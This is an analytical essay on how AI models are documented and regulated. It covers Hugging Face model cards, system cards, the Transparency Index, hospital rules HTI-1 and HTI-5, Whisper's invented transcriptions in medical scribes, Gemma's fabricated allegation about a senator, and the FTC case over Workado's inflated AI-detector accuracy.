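Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, adopted model cards as its usual form of documentation but left developers largely free to choose their contents. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to identify each card's sections.

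| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers wrote most about how they had trained the model. They wrote much less about how well it worked and where it failed, which they would have had to find out. Limitations sections were also becoming less common.

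Of the sections on uses that some cards included, 58.2% described the task the model was for, sometimes very precisely, as with one model for generating tweets about Indian politics. Only 8.1% mentioned misuse or out-of-scope use, though the figure was 44.6% for the 100 most downloaded models.

Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 got it from software that builds a model and writes part of the card automatically. Developers rarely wrote the section themselves, so automatic tools might be an easy way to fill in the other sections too.

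In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model draft cards for 48 models from the models' papers and files. Just over half of the drafts were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. The drafts differed more from the human-written cards in sections that need judgment, such as caveats and recommendations. A stronger language model would presumably write better drafts, but it couldn't report the results of tests that nobody had run.

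Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a card affects downloads. They picked 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, spent about 40 minutes writing a detailed card for each. The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart, and compared downloads in the three weeks before and after. They also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they left alone, so they could subtract any change that affected the whole site.

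In the first batch of 26 models, average weekly downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models, so the cards made no visible difference. In the second batch of 16, downloads rose by 29%, while the comparison models showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That is possible, but an effect that appears only in the smaller batch is weak evidence that the cards increase downloads.

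A bigger problem for this report is that downloads measure popularity. A good out-of-scope entry should lead some people not to download the model, so a card that prevented mistaken use could lower downloads and look like a failure in this experiment. Testing whether cards change how people use a model requires experiments on readers.

Later samples suggest that developers now mention uses more often. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60% of 100 Hugging Face cards. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 8.1%, which covers only cards with a section on uses and comes from a far larger collection that includes many obscure models. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined ten cards closely. Almost all gave intended uses, but fewer gave limitations or inappropriate uses. Earlier researchers had praised half of these cards, so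 ordinary cards are probably worse.

Warnings in model cards also vary in how easily a reader can act on them. The card for Falcon-180B, a large language model, lists the supported languages as a limitation, so someone who needs a different language knows to choose another model. Black Forest Labs rules out using its image generator FLUX.1 for fact-checking. OpenAI warns against using its speech-recognition model Whisper for autonomous decision-making, which leaves the reader to decide what counts as a decision. A company that automatically routes phone calls based on what callers say may not think the warning applies to it.

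Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers may see model cards merely as marketing tools. This would explain why cards list intended uses so much more often than limitations, since a list of uses also works as an advertisement.

### Popular models in 2026

By 2026 Hugging Face had more than 2.6 million public models. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 66,909 of them to find out what distinguishes the popular ones. Card length was the best single predictor of popularity. The median card was 451 words long for the most downloaded 10% of models and 234 words long for the bottom 80%. The study can't show that long cards cause popularity, because well-known developers may have more users and more time to write.

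The researchers also read 18 popular cards in full. Seventeen included code for running the model, but a keyword search found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in only 12. The sample is small, and a card counted toward the 12 if it had any one of these sections, so the share with a proper section on intended use may be lower.

Documentation matters more for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't see or stop what users do with them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, checked the 500 most downloaded on 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, whereas Liang and colleagues had found cards for fewer than half of models. Of these 500, 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy.

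The safety material often lacked detail. Chae and colleagues complain about disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" that don't explain how the developer tested the model, what went wrong or under what conditions. Such a warning is of little use to a business because it applies equally to every language model.

Chae and colleagues found that, within the top 500, more popular models did not have fuller safety documentation. They looked only at models that were already successful, and counted words about safety and governance. Wu and colleagues compared popular models with many little-used ones, and measured the length of the whole card, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. Having users seems to be associated with longer cards, but not with more writing about risk.

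Who made the model mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards contained many safety-related terms, while those for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, contained few. Meta includes its usage rules in the licence for its Llama models. Google publishes a separate policy for its Gemma models and refers to it in their cards. Alibaba also has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it, so a developer who reads everything that comes with the model would not learn of it. Qwen made up 19.2% of the top 500, so this omission affects many users.

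Chae and colleagues conclude that cards should inform, policies should set limits, and licences should make those limits binding.

### System cards and the Transparency Index

The 2019 template suits a narrow model, such as a smile detector, better than a modern chatbot. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the template's guidance predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. The leading developers have partly solved this by publishing much longer documents, often called system cards, with their new models. A system card covers both the model and its safeguards, such as filters and abuse monitoring.

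This is a problem for anyone who builds on the model. If a chatbot refuses to give drug doses, the model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. A company that rents the model without the filter needs to know which. *EvalCards* raises a similar objection to an older kind of document that describes a whole AI service, saying the document would have to be adapted to separate evidence about the model from facts about the service around it.

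System cards also tend to focus on whether a model could help with an attack or escape its developer's control, which is a different subject from intended use. A law firm choosing a research tool wants to know how often the model invents cases, and even a long, excellent account of those risks could leave that out.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures disclosure more broadly, scoring major AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models, including how they build them and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new companies and harder questions in 2025.

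The scores also do not follow the usual division between open and closed developers. Among open developers, which publish their models' parameters, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. According to the index, these five want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, so the results partly reflect the effort put into reporting.

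Chae and colleagues found Meta's cards unusually rich in safety-related terms. Meta's position in the index shows that a company can write a lot about safety in its cards and still leave out most of the information the index covers, so judging a developer by the length of its safety section can be misleading.

AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, which suggests that being scored can change what a company publishes. But this is only one company, and the overall average hardly changed between those years.

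### The sepsis model

Hospitals had a particular reason to want better documentation. Epic's sepsis model had a clear purpose, but when one hospital checked, it performed worse than the company had claimed.

Epic's own figures for the model ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. Each is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who goes on to develop sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 1 would be perfect and 0.5 no better than tossing a coin. The model scored 0.63 in an independent test that Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in 2021, covering 38,455 stays at the university's hospital.

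The practical results were worse than that number sounds. At the alert setting the hospital used, the model missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. It also raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis or would develop it, so a nurse who checked every alert would soon learn to distrust them.

A hospital considering Epic's sepsis model would have needed to know where Epic had tested it, on which patients, and whether anyone outside the company had repeated the test. A purpose statement such as "for early detection of sepsis in adult inpatients" would not have helped. With the test details, the hospital could at least have asked to try the model on its own records before switching it on. Such details belong in a model card's evaluation and quantitative sections, which developers on Hugging Face mostly leave out.

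### HTI-1 makes the card compulsory

In December 2023 the US government made something very like a model card compulsory for predictive tools in hospital software. The rule, HTI-1, came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services. ONC sets the criteria for certifying electronic health records. Certification is voluntary in principle, but vendors have a strong reason to want it because hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes.

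Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on health-care AI, describes what the rule required. Starting in January 2025, vendors whose certified software included predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts or readmission risk scores, had to give users access to 31 pieces of information about each tool. These included who built it and who funded it, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how the developer validated it, and how well it performed. Developers also had to list uses they cautioned against and explain how they would maintain and monitor the tool.

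The list has a lot in common with the nine sections of the model card proposed in 2019. The main difference is that a developer on Hugging Face can leave a section blank without penalty, whereas a vendor of hospital software that did so risked losing its certification. The rule also put the information inside the software clinicians already used, so they did not have to find a document on a company's website.

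HTI-1 set no minimum standard of performance, so a vendor could comply by truthfully reporting a score of 0.63. The rule relied on hospitals to read the scores and choose better tools, or on vendors to improve their tools to avoid the embarrassment of others seeing poor results.

This was still unusually demanding for a disclosure rule, because it covered small predictive models as well as large ones. Chae and colleagues note that the safety disclosures required by the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A sepsis predictor is far smaller, but it affects whether a patient gets antibiotics in time.

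### HTI-5 takes it away again

ONC proposed a broad deregulatory rule, HTI-5, in December 2025 and finalised it on 26 October 2026. The final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC significantly scaled back its original plan. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) notes that the final rule still ends the model card requirement. Vendors no longer have to provide the 31 pieces of information to keep their certification.

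ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, gives general reasons for the deregulation. ONC wants to reduce the burden on software developers, give developers and hospitals more flexibility, and encourage innovation. It expects easier certification to bring more companies into the market, which would give hospitals more choice. It also wants to focus the programme on the technical standards that let different systems exchange health data.

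These are respectable aims, and the burden is real, since a vendor with dozens of predictive tools had to keep 31 entries up to date for each one. But the $1.55 billion in the headlines is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so it gives little idea of what the cards cost. The argument about choice is also weaker for predictive tools than for most software, because a hospital with five sepsis alerts to choose from gains little from the fifth if it can't tell which one works.

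The best argument for repeal would be that nobody read the cards, but there seems to be little published evidence on how often clinicians opened them or whether any hospital rejected a tool because of what it found there. Researchers had little time to study this, because the requirement had been in force for less than two years when ONC finalised its removal.

The nearest evidence comes from the Netherlands, where HTI-1 never applied. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts about software that supports clinical decisions. The experts tended to offer technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians cared more about how to use a result and what to do next. The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, and reported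 little support when the software was uncertain or wrong.

Sixteen interviews in another country suggest that busy ward doctors were never the most promising readers of the cards, though they can't show whether American doctors used them. If clinicians rely on their hospital to vet the software, the people who most need to see the test results are on the committee that decides whether to buy it or switch it on. A count of how rarely doctors clicked on the information would miss these readers, even though one careful committee member could protect thousands of patients.

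A much shorter card would probably have worked better for doctors. An entry such as "if the alert fires, check the patient's lactate; it misses many cases, so do not be reassured if it doesn't fire" answers the question the Dutch clinicians were asking. ONC could have kept the full list for purchasers and required two or three such sentences for everyone else, which would also have partly addressed the complaint about burden.

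ONC's rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, with some amendments following on 1 January 2027. Vendors can keep providing the information after that, and a large hospital group can require it by contract, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. The Future of Life Institute found that customer demand was not making AI developers disclose their models' reliability, so the small hospital has little reason to expect that demand will make its vendor do so. If the vendor stops publishing test results, the hospital will have to test the sepsis alert on its own patients or trust the vendor's claims.

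## Whisper and Gemma: models used outside their stated purpose

Besides predicting sepsis, hospitals use AI for the more routine job of writing up appointments. An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts a note from it. The company Nabla built a popular scribe from Whisper, a speech-to-text model that its developer, OpenAI, had advised against using in high-risk domains.

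### What OpenAI told people about Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper on 21 September 2022 and let anyone download it. In the launch announcement, *Introducing Whisper* (2022), OpenAI claimed that the model "approaches human level robustness and accuracy" on English speech. The company offered it as a foundation for useful applications and hoped developers would add voice interfaces to many more applications.

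Whisper's model card was more cautious. A later version, Hugging Face's *Whisper*, combines OpenAI's text with additions by the website's staff. It names AI researchers as the main intended users but suggests that developers might also find the model useful. It recommends against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where mistakes could have serious results, and strongly recommends testing the model in the user's own setting before deployment. It also states that Whisper sometimes transcribes words nobody said. Hugging Face's *Model Card*, a copy of an older card, gives the same advice about high-risk domains.

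OpenAI conceded in Whisper's model card that nobody can restrict a released model to its "intended" uses. The licence permits almost any use, including commercial use.

OpenAI's warning became weaker as other companies redistributed Whisper. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *openai-whisper-large*, advises using the model "with caution in high-risk domains", which permits what OpenAI recommended against. NVIDIA describes its version as "ready for commercial use" and links to OpenAI's card. A developer who found Whisper in either catalogue would have to read the original card to learn what OpenAI had advised.

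OpenAI set stricter terms for customers who used Whisper through its paid service than for people who downloaded the model, whom it was less able to supervise. A spokesperson quoted by Fox, in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, said the company's policies prohibit the paying customers from using Whisper in certain high-stakes decisions, while the card for the downloadable model only makes recommendations.

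### How often Whisper invents text

The most careful evidence comes from *Careless Whisper*, a peer-reviewed study by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024). They used recorded interviews in which people retold fairy tales, described pictures or talked about their lives. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's paid service in April and May 2023.

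The researchers looked for invented text in clips where the two transcripts differed from each other and contained more words than the speaker had said, because Whisper usually transcribed real speech the same way each time, while the text it invented tended to change. When one person said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a recipe that called for softened butter in one run and an egg wash in the other.

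The researchers checked the candidates by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an underestimate for that period, because the method misses invented text that came out the same both times.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the transcripts containing invented text to be harmful. Violent or sexual content and stereotypes appeared in 19%, and made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%. In 8%, they found what they called false authority, such as a fake website address or "Thank you for watching!" A doctor would notice and delete that last phrase in a patient's notes, but an invented illness is much more dangerous because it looks like something the patient might have said.

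Transcripts of clips from speakers with aphasia contained invented text more often (1.7%, against 1.2% for the other speakers). On average, 41% of each of their clips contained no voice, compared with 15% for the others, so pauses seem to be part of the cause. Medical appointments also have many pauses, for instance while a doctor listens to a patient's chest. In Healthcare Brew's *OpenAI's transcription tool Whisper makes up words patients have never said*, Koenecke suggested cutting out silences before transcription. A developer could act on that advice more easily than on a warning about high-risk domains.

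The researchers found no comparable invented text when they ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. This suggests that the problem is avoidable, but the comparison doesn't rank the services fairly, because the researchers had selected clips on which Whisper failed and the other services might have failed on different ones.

OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023. When the researchers retested the 187 clips that December, only 12 of the transcripts still contained invented text. They also retested 250 clips drawn at random from the full set and found one new case.

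Burke and Schellmann's *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation, made the problem widely known in October 2024. It reported the 187 clips but left out the improvement after OpenAI's update. The investigation and the study are not fully independent, because Schellmann worked on both and the Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation, helped to fund both, as AP disclosed.

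Burke and Schellmann also interviewed people who had found invented text far more often. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found it in eight out of ten transcripts. One engineer initially found it in about half of more than 100 hours of transcriptions, and another developer found it in nearly every one of 26,000 transcripts. These are anecdotes, and Burke and Schellmann don't explain how anyone counted.

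The anecdotes don't necessarily contradict the study, because a meeting transcript is much longer than a sentence. A two-hour meeting contains 720 ten-second clips, and at a rate of 1.4% about ten of them would include invented text. At the same rate, the transcript of a fifteen-minute medical appointment in spring 2023 would have had about a 70% chance of containing at least one invented passage. This estimate is rough because it assumes that errors occur independently and that appointments sound like the recordings in the study. The risk after OpenAI's update was presumably much lower.

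Researchers have since tested Whisper on recordings with no speech, for which the correct transcript is blank. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a later version of Whisper, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that the same version produced text for 86.88% of theirs. Results vary widely with the choice of recordings and settings, and neither figure estimates errors in a real appointment. But the fault remains in a model that people can still download. Aparin and colleagues reduced their figure to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, with only a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

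OpenAI's claim of near-human accuracy could be fair on average and still mislead a hospital. Developers usually measure accuracy by counting wrong words. Koenecke and colleagues point out that this can hide invented text, because a misspelling that any reader could correct may count as much as a word in a made-up diagnosis. A human typist will mishear words but is unlikely to add a sentence when nobody is talking. OpenAI disclosed the inventions in the model card but not how often they occurred, and a rate for silent recordings would have been much more informative for developers.

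### Nabla's version

Burke and Schellmann reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, had started using Nabla's scribe. Nabla estimated that the scribe had transcribed 7 million medical visits.

Nabla replied within days. In *How Nabla uses Whisper*, Raison and Humeau, both Nabla employees at the time, explained that the company had spent three years and $5 million training its own model, starting from Whisper and using 7,000 hours of medical conversations that it had collected and annotated by hand. Nabla's software extracts facts from the transcript to write a note, rather than putting the transcript directly into the patient's record. A language model checks each fact against the transcript and what is known about the patient, and the clinician then reviews the note shortly after the appointment.

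The automatic check compares the note with the transcript, so it may not catch a drug that the speech model invented and put in the transcript. The recording would reveal the mistake, but Nabla does not keep recordings by default. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told AP, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Raison and Humeau defend this default on privacy grounds and say that clinicians can choose to keep a recording if the patient consents and their employer allows it.

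That leaves the clinician as the main safeguard. Clinicians were in the room and will notice many mistakes, but some are easy to miss, especially in a hurry. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* gives the example of a system writing "upper left canine" when the speaker had said "upper right canine".

Nabla also ran its model on the 187 clips from the study. Nabla (2024) reported that human reviewers checked the results three times and found no invented text. OpenAI's update had already fixed all but 12 of the clips, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The clips were also ones on which an old version of Whisper had failed, so they reveal little about where Nabla's model might fail. Fresh recordings of appointments, with long silences, would have been a better test.

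Even so, it would be hard to call Nabla's product a misuse of Whisper. One could argue that it was, because doctors prescribe drugs based on medical notes, which makes note-taking a high-risk domain even if a note is not itself a decision. But OpenAI's card also included advice that developers test Whisper in their own setting before deploying it. Nabla went further by retraining the model, then sold the result for a narrow purpose, drafting notes for clinicians to check. Like a company that builds a legal research service on someone else's language model, Nabla has a product with its own purpose and has to show that it works.

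There is independent evidence that retraining can greatly improve Whisper's performance. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training it at a hospital in Taiwan on the speech of nurses, who mix Mandarin with English medical terms. The error rate fell from 44.79% to 6.67%. The mixed languages had made the initial error rate unusually high, so a scribe for English-speaking doctors would probably gain less from retraining. A language model then turned the transcripts into notes, and on average about 2.5% of the statements in a note had no support in a human transcript. Nurses reviewed every note before uploading it.

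A company that put Whisper into a medical app without retraining or testing it would have a much weaker defence. Fox mentions Hint Health, which added OpenAI's paid Whisper service to its app so doctors could record and transcribe consultations. Whether that went against OpenAI's advice depends partly on what testing Hint Health did first.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial, was a stronger test of Nabla's product. The researchers assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Nabla, a rival scribe from Microsoft or their usual way of writing notes. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the trial covered 72,000 appointments, and physicians using Nabla spent nearly 10% less time on documentation than those without a scribe. Both scribes also showed some benefit for burnout. However, Xi (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects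 on documentation time* that both still produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

The trial ran from November 2024 to January 2025, so AP's story did not stop these physicians from trying Nabla. The trial's results are much more useful to a hospital than OpenAI's model card, because the researchers tested the finished product on the job Nabla sells it for.

### Whisper after the investigation

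OpenAI has since released newer transcription models. Real Python describes Whisper as a legacy option in OpenAI's paid service, although OpenAI still directs people to it for subtitles and translation into English. OpenAI can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded. Burke and Schellmann reported that people had downloaded one version more than 4.2 million times in a single month.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) argues that Whisper is still the most widely used speech model, regardless of its ranking. It also points out that other developers have trained models, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, so those models can inherit its faults. People who use them may never see OpenAI's model card for Whisper.

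*La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) describes a warning from Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, that AI scribes still get drug names and diagnoses wrong and that patients are often the first to notice. The British medicines regulator has decided not to class these scribes as medical devices, which leaves England without national oversight of their safety and effectiveness. The warning covers scribes in general, so it can't show how many of the errors come from Whisper.

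### Gemma and Senator Blackburn

Google's Gemma is a family of small language models, some of which can run on a phone or laptop. In autumn 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to complain that Gemma had made up a crime. When someone asked about rape accusations against her, it described an allegation by a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign. She wrote that there had never been such an accusation, that the trooper did not exist, and that the campaign had taken place in 1998. Gemma's links to supposedly supporting news articles led to error pages and unrelated stories. A press release from her office, *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), reproduces a news report on the letter.

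Google responded on 31 October in a post on X, which VentureBeat quotes. It described AI Studio, the website where people could try Gemma, as a tool for developers, and noted that users had to attest that they were developers. Google had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions there. "We never intended this to be a consumer tool or model," it wrote. It removed Gemma from AI Studio but kept it available through its API, which lets developers connect their own software to the model.

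According to Google, this was mistaken use, because people were relying on Gemma for facts and Google had not designed it for that. This is partly consistent with how Google had presented Gemma. According to the news report, Google had promoted it to developers as a family of open, lightweight models they could build into their own products.

But developers build products for other people. If a shop puts Gemma into a customer-service app, consumers will ask it factual questions, such as when the shop closes. Google also wrote that its Gemma models were "not meant for factual assistance", which would rule out this app and many others. Developers would not guess this restriction from the promotional description. Google may have had good reasons for it, but when a company first emphasises a restriction after a scandal, people may suspect it of narrowing the model's purpose to avoid responsibility.

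The attestation was also a poor safeguard against this kind of error. Anyone could claim to be a developer, and VentureBeat describes AI Studio as friendlier to beginners than Vertex AI, Google's other platform. A real developer who asked the same question could have received the same false allegation, and it would still have harmed Blackburn's reputation.

### Who had a reason to pay attention

Nabla knew about Whisper's limits and had a commercial reason to take them seriously, since hospitals won't keep paying for notes that contain invented symptoms. Raison and Humeau wrote that Whisper's "well-documented limitations" were the reason the company had spent so much on its own model. Their statement is the best evidence in either case that documentation changed what somebody did, but it is weak, because they were defending their company after a damaging news story and the limitations were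 documented in research as well as in OpenAI's card. Nabla would also have needed a model that understood medical vocabulary, and it describes testing Whisper and competing models on medical terms before building its own.

Doctors had little reason to read the card for one component of a product their hospital had chosen. They saw Nabla's reminders to check each note, which were more useful to them. Patients were even less likely to read the card. Burke and Schellmann report that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, refused to sign a consent form at her child's appointment because it would have let the health network share the recording with technology companies. She objected on privacy grounds, and a patient who signs such a form may learn nothing about how often the scribe makes mistakes.

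People who opened AI Studio to ask Gemma a question encountered a statement about its intended users, but wanting an answer gave them a reason to ignore it. Blackburn may never have used Gemma. A purpose statement can warn users, but it does little for someone the model defames.

Public criticism had a clearer effect than either purpose statement. Nabla published its test of the 187 clips four days after AP's story, and in December 2024 it published *Raising the bar for AI-powered clinical documentation*, an account of how it evaluates its product. Google kept Gemma on AI Studio after Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued the company over false claims that he was a sexual abuser, which he said its models, including Gemma, had generated. It removed Gemma from AI Studio only after Senator Blackburn complained in a letter.

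Removing Gemma from AI Studio probably did more to prevent mistaken use than the attestation had, because someone with a casual question is unlikely to set up API access. It didn't make the model's answers more accurate in products developers had already built with it. It also inconvenienced the developers Google said it had made Gemma for. When VentureBeat asked, Google didn't clarify whether it had saved their existing AI Studio projects.

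## Workado and Copilot: marketing that went beyond the documentation

Nabla retrained Whisper on thousands of hours of medical conversations before it had a product for doctors. Workado, an Arizona company that sells tools for writing marketing copy, also built a product on a model that anyone could download. It advertised the product as 98% accurate, but according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, Workado neither retrained the model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers wrote.

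### The detector and its advertisements

Workado, then called Content at Scale, ran a website where people could paste in text to check whether it looked machine-written. The detector coloured suspicious sentences red or orange and the rest green. The FTC's *Complaint* describes the customers as mainly advertisers, marketers, students and other writers. They could use the detector free within limits, and from September 2023 to August 2024 they could pay $49 a month for unlimited use. Subscribers also got suggested rewrites of the flagged passages, so some of them probably wanted to pass off AI text as their own.

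Workado advertised "98.3% accuracy" on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. It also claimed to have trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. The FTC alleged that the training claim was untrue and that the accuracy figure came from someone else's test on a different kind of writing. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

### What the model's documentation contained

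The model came from Hugging Face, where it was called roberta-academic-detector. Two students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Nicolai Thorer Sivesind and Andreas Bentzen Winje, had built it for a bachelor's thesis on detecting machine-generated text in academia.

The students' Hugging Face model card, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, covers twelve detectors. They trained some on introductions to Wikipedia articles, some on research abstracts and some on a mixture. Workado picked a detector trained on 20,000 abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Its training data included nothing from Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

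The card lists this detector's accuracy as 98.2% in a table headed "in-domain", which means the students tested it on the same kind of text they had trained it on. A machine-learning engineer would understand the heading, but someone in marketing might not. The card has no section on intended or out-of-scope uses, so the nearest thing to a purpose statement is the word "academic" in the model's name.

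The students made all but one of their edits to the card in May 2023, according to the edit history of *roberta-academic-detector* (andreas122001, 2023). The earliest advertisement the FTC reproduced dates from October 2023, so Workado had time to read the card first.

An out-of-scope entry would have been useful, but it probably wouldn't have stopped Workado. According to the FTC, the students had also published much worse results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI texts. Workado could have found these figures but used the one for abstracts. The same project's mixed detectors, which had seen some Wikipedia text, would have been closer to what the advertisements described, though none of the twelve detectors had learned from blog posts or marketing copy.

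### How many texts out of 1,000

If a customer checked 1,000 texts, half written by people and half by AI, the detector would misjudge 17 of them at its advertised accuracy of 98.3%.

For research abstracts this is about right. The card's 98.2% accuracy amounts to 18 mistakes in 1,000 abstracts. The detector catches 99.7% of AI abstracts, so it misses about two of the 500. The other 16 mistakes are human-written abstracts that it wrongly flags as AI.

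For other kinds of text, an accuracy of 74.5% means 255 mistakes in 1,000 texts, 15 times as many as the advertisements implied. If 500 of those texts are AI-written, the detector catches 53.2% of them, or 266, and misses 234. The other 21 mistakes are human texts that it wrongly flags as AI. This calculation assumes that both of the FTC's figures come from the same test and that the test had equal numbers of human and AI texts, which the complaint does not specify.

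The kind of mistake also changes. On abstracts the detector mostly accuses innocent people, while on other text it mostly lets AI writing through.

The total also depends on who uses it. A magazine editor might receive 900 human articles and 100 AI ones, while a marketer checking a batch of chatbot output has only AI text. With the same error rates, the results for these cases are roughly as follows.

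| 1,000 texts | Abstracts: human texts flagged | Abstracts: AI texts missed | Other text: human texts flagged | Other text: AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 human, 500 AI | 16 | 2 | 21 | 234 |
| 900 human, 100 AI | 30 | 0 | 38 | 47 |
| All AI | 0 | 3 | 0 | 468 |

For the magazine editor, the detector would make 85 mistakes in 1,000 articles, an accuracy of about 91%, but it would still miss nearly half the AI articles. It would flag 91 articles, 38 of them written by people, so an editor who rejected every flagged article would be wrong about four times in ten. The marketer has the opposite problem, because the detector labels 468 pieces of AI copy as human-written.

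These figures also show that the FTC described the detector a little too harshly. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* quotes Chris Mufarrige, head of the agency's consumer-protection bureau, as saying the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is nearly true for the marketer, since a coin would also flag about half of the AI texts. But a coin would flag half of the human texts too, while this detector, on the assumptions above, flagged about 4% of them.

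### Evidence before the claim

The FTC brought the case under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a note by the law firm Reed Smith, summarises the test for deception as a material claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" roughly means important to the consumer's decision.

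An advertiser must also have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before making it. This is the legal duty of substantiation. How much evidence is enough depends on several factors, which the National Advertising Division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), a decision by the American advertising industry's own watchdog, lists:

- the type of product and the type of claim
- how much consumers gain if the claim is true
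- how easily the advertiser could get evidence
- what happens if the claim is false
- how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable

Most of these factors count against Workado. Testing the detector would have cost little, because the company could have collected a few hundred blog posts, had chatbots write a few hundred more and counted the mistakes. A false claim could also do serious harm. The complaint mentions students wrongly accused of cheating and journalists whose articles are rejected. Workado could instead have made a weaker claim that had some evidence behind it, such as "Catches about half of AI-written marketing copy", although this probably would not have sold many subscriptions.

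Advertisers must have evidence for a claim when they make it. The FTC charged that Workado's accuracy figure was false or misleading, or that the company couldn't substantiate it at the time. A company that guesses a number therefore breaks the rule even if the number turns out to be right. This makes a regulator's job much easier, because it can bring a case without first measuring a product's true accuracy. The duty would also cover a frontier developer's factual claims about safety.

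The evidence also has to match the claim. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains that the model could not reach 98% accuracy "for its intended purpose" because the students had trained it on academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing text. The FTC worked out that purpose from what Workado sold and to whom, without needing a purpose statement from the model card.

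### What the order requires

All three FTC commissioners voted to approve a final order against Workado in August 2025. The main term of the *Decision and Order* bars the company from making misleading or unsupported claims about how well any of its products detect AI-generated content, including images. Workado must support these claims with "competent and reliable evidence" that qualified people have produced and assessed objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The evidence must be scientific where experts would expect it to be.

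Workado's evidence must also be recent enough each time it repeats the claim. This matters because testing a detector on text from an old chatbot shows little about how well it works on text from a new one. CyberScoop reads the requirement to mean that Workado must rerun its tests and update its software whenever it makes a claim. That reading goes slightly beyond the wording, which would let the company keep an old detector as long as it described the detector's accuracy honestly.

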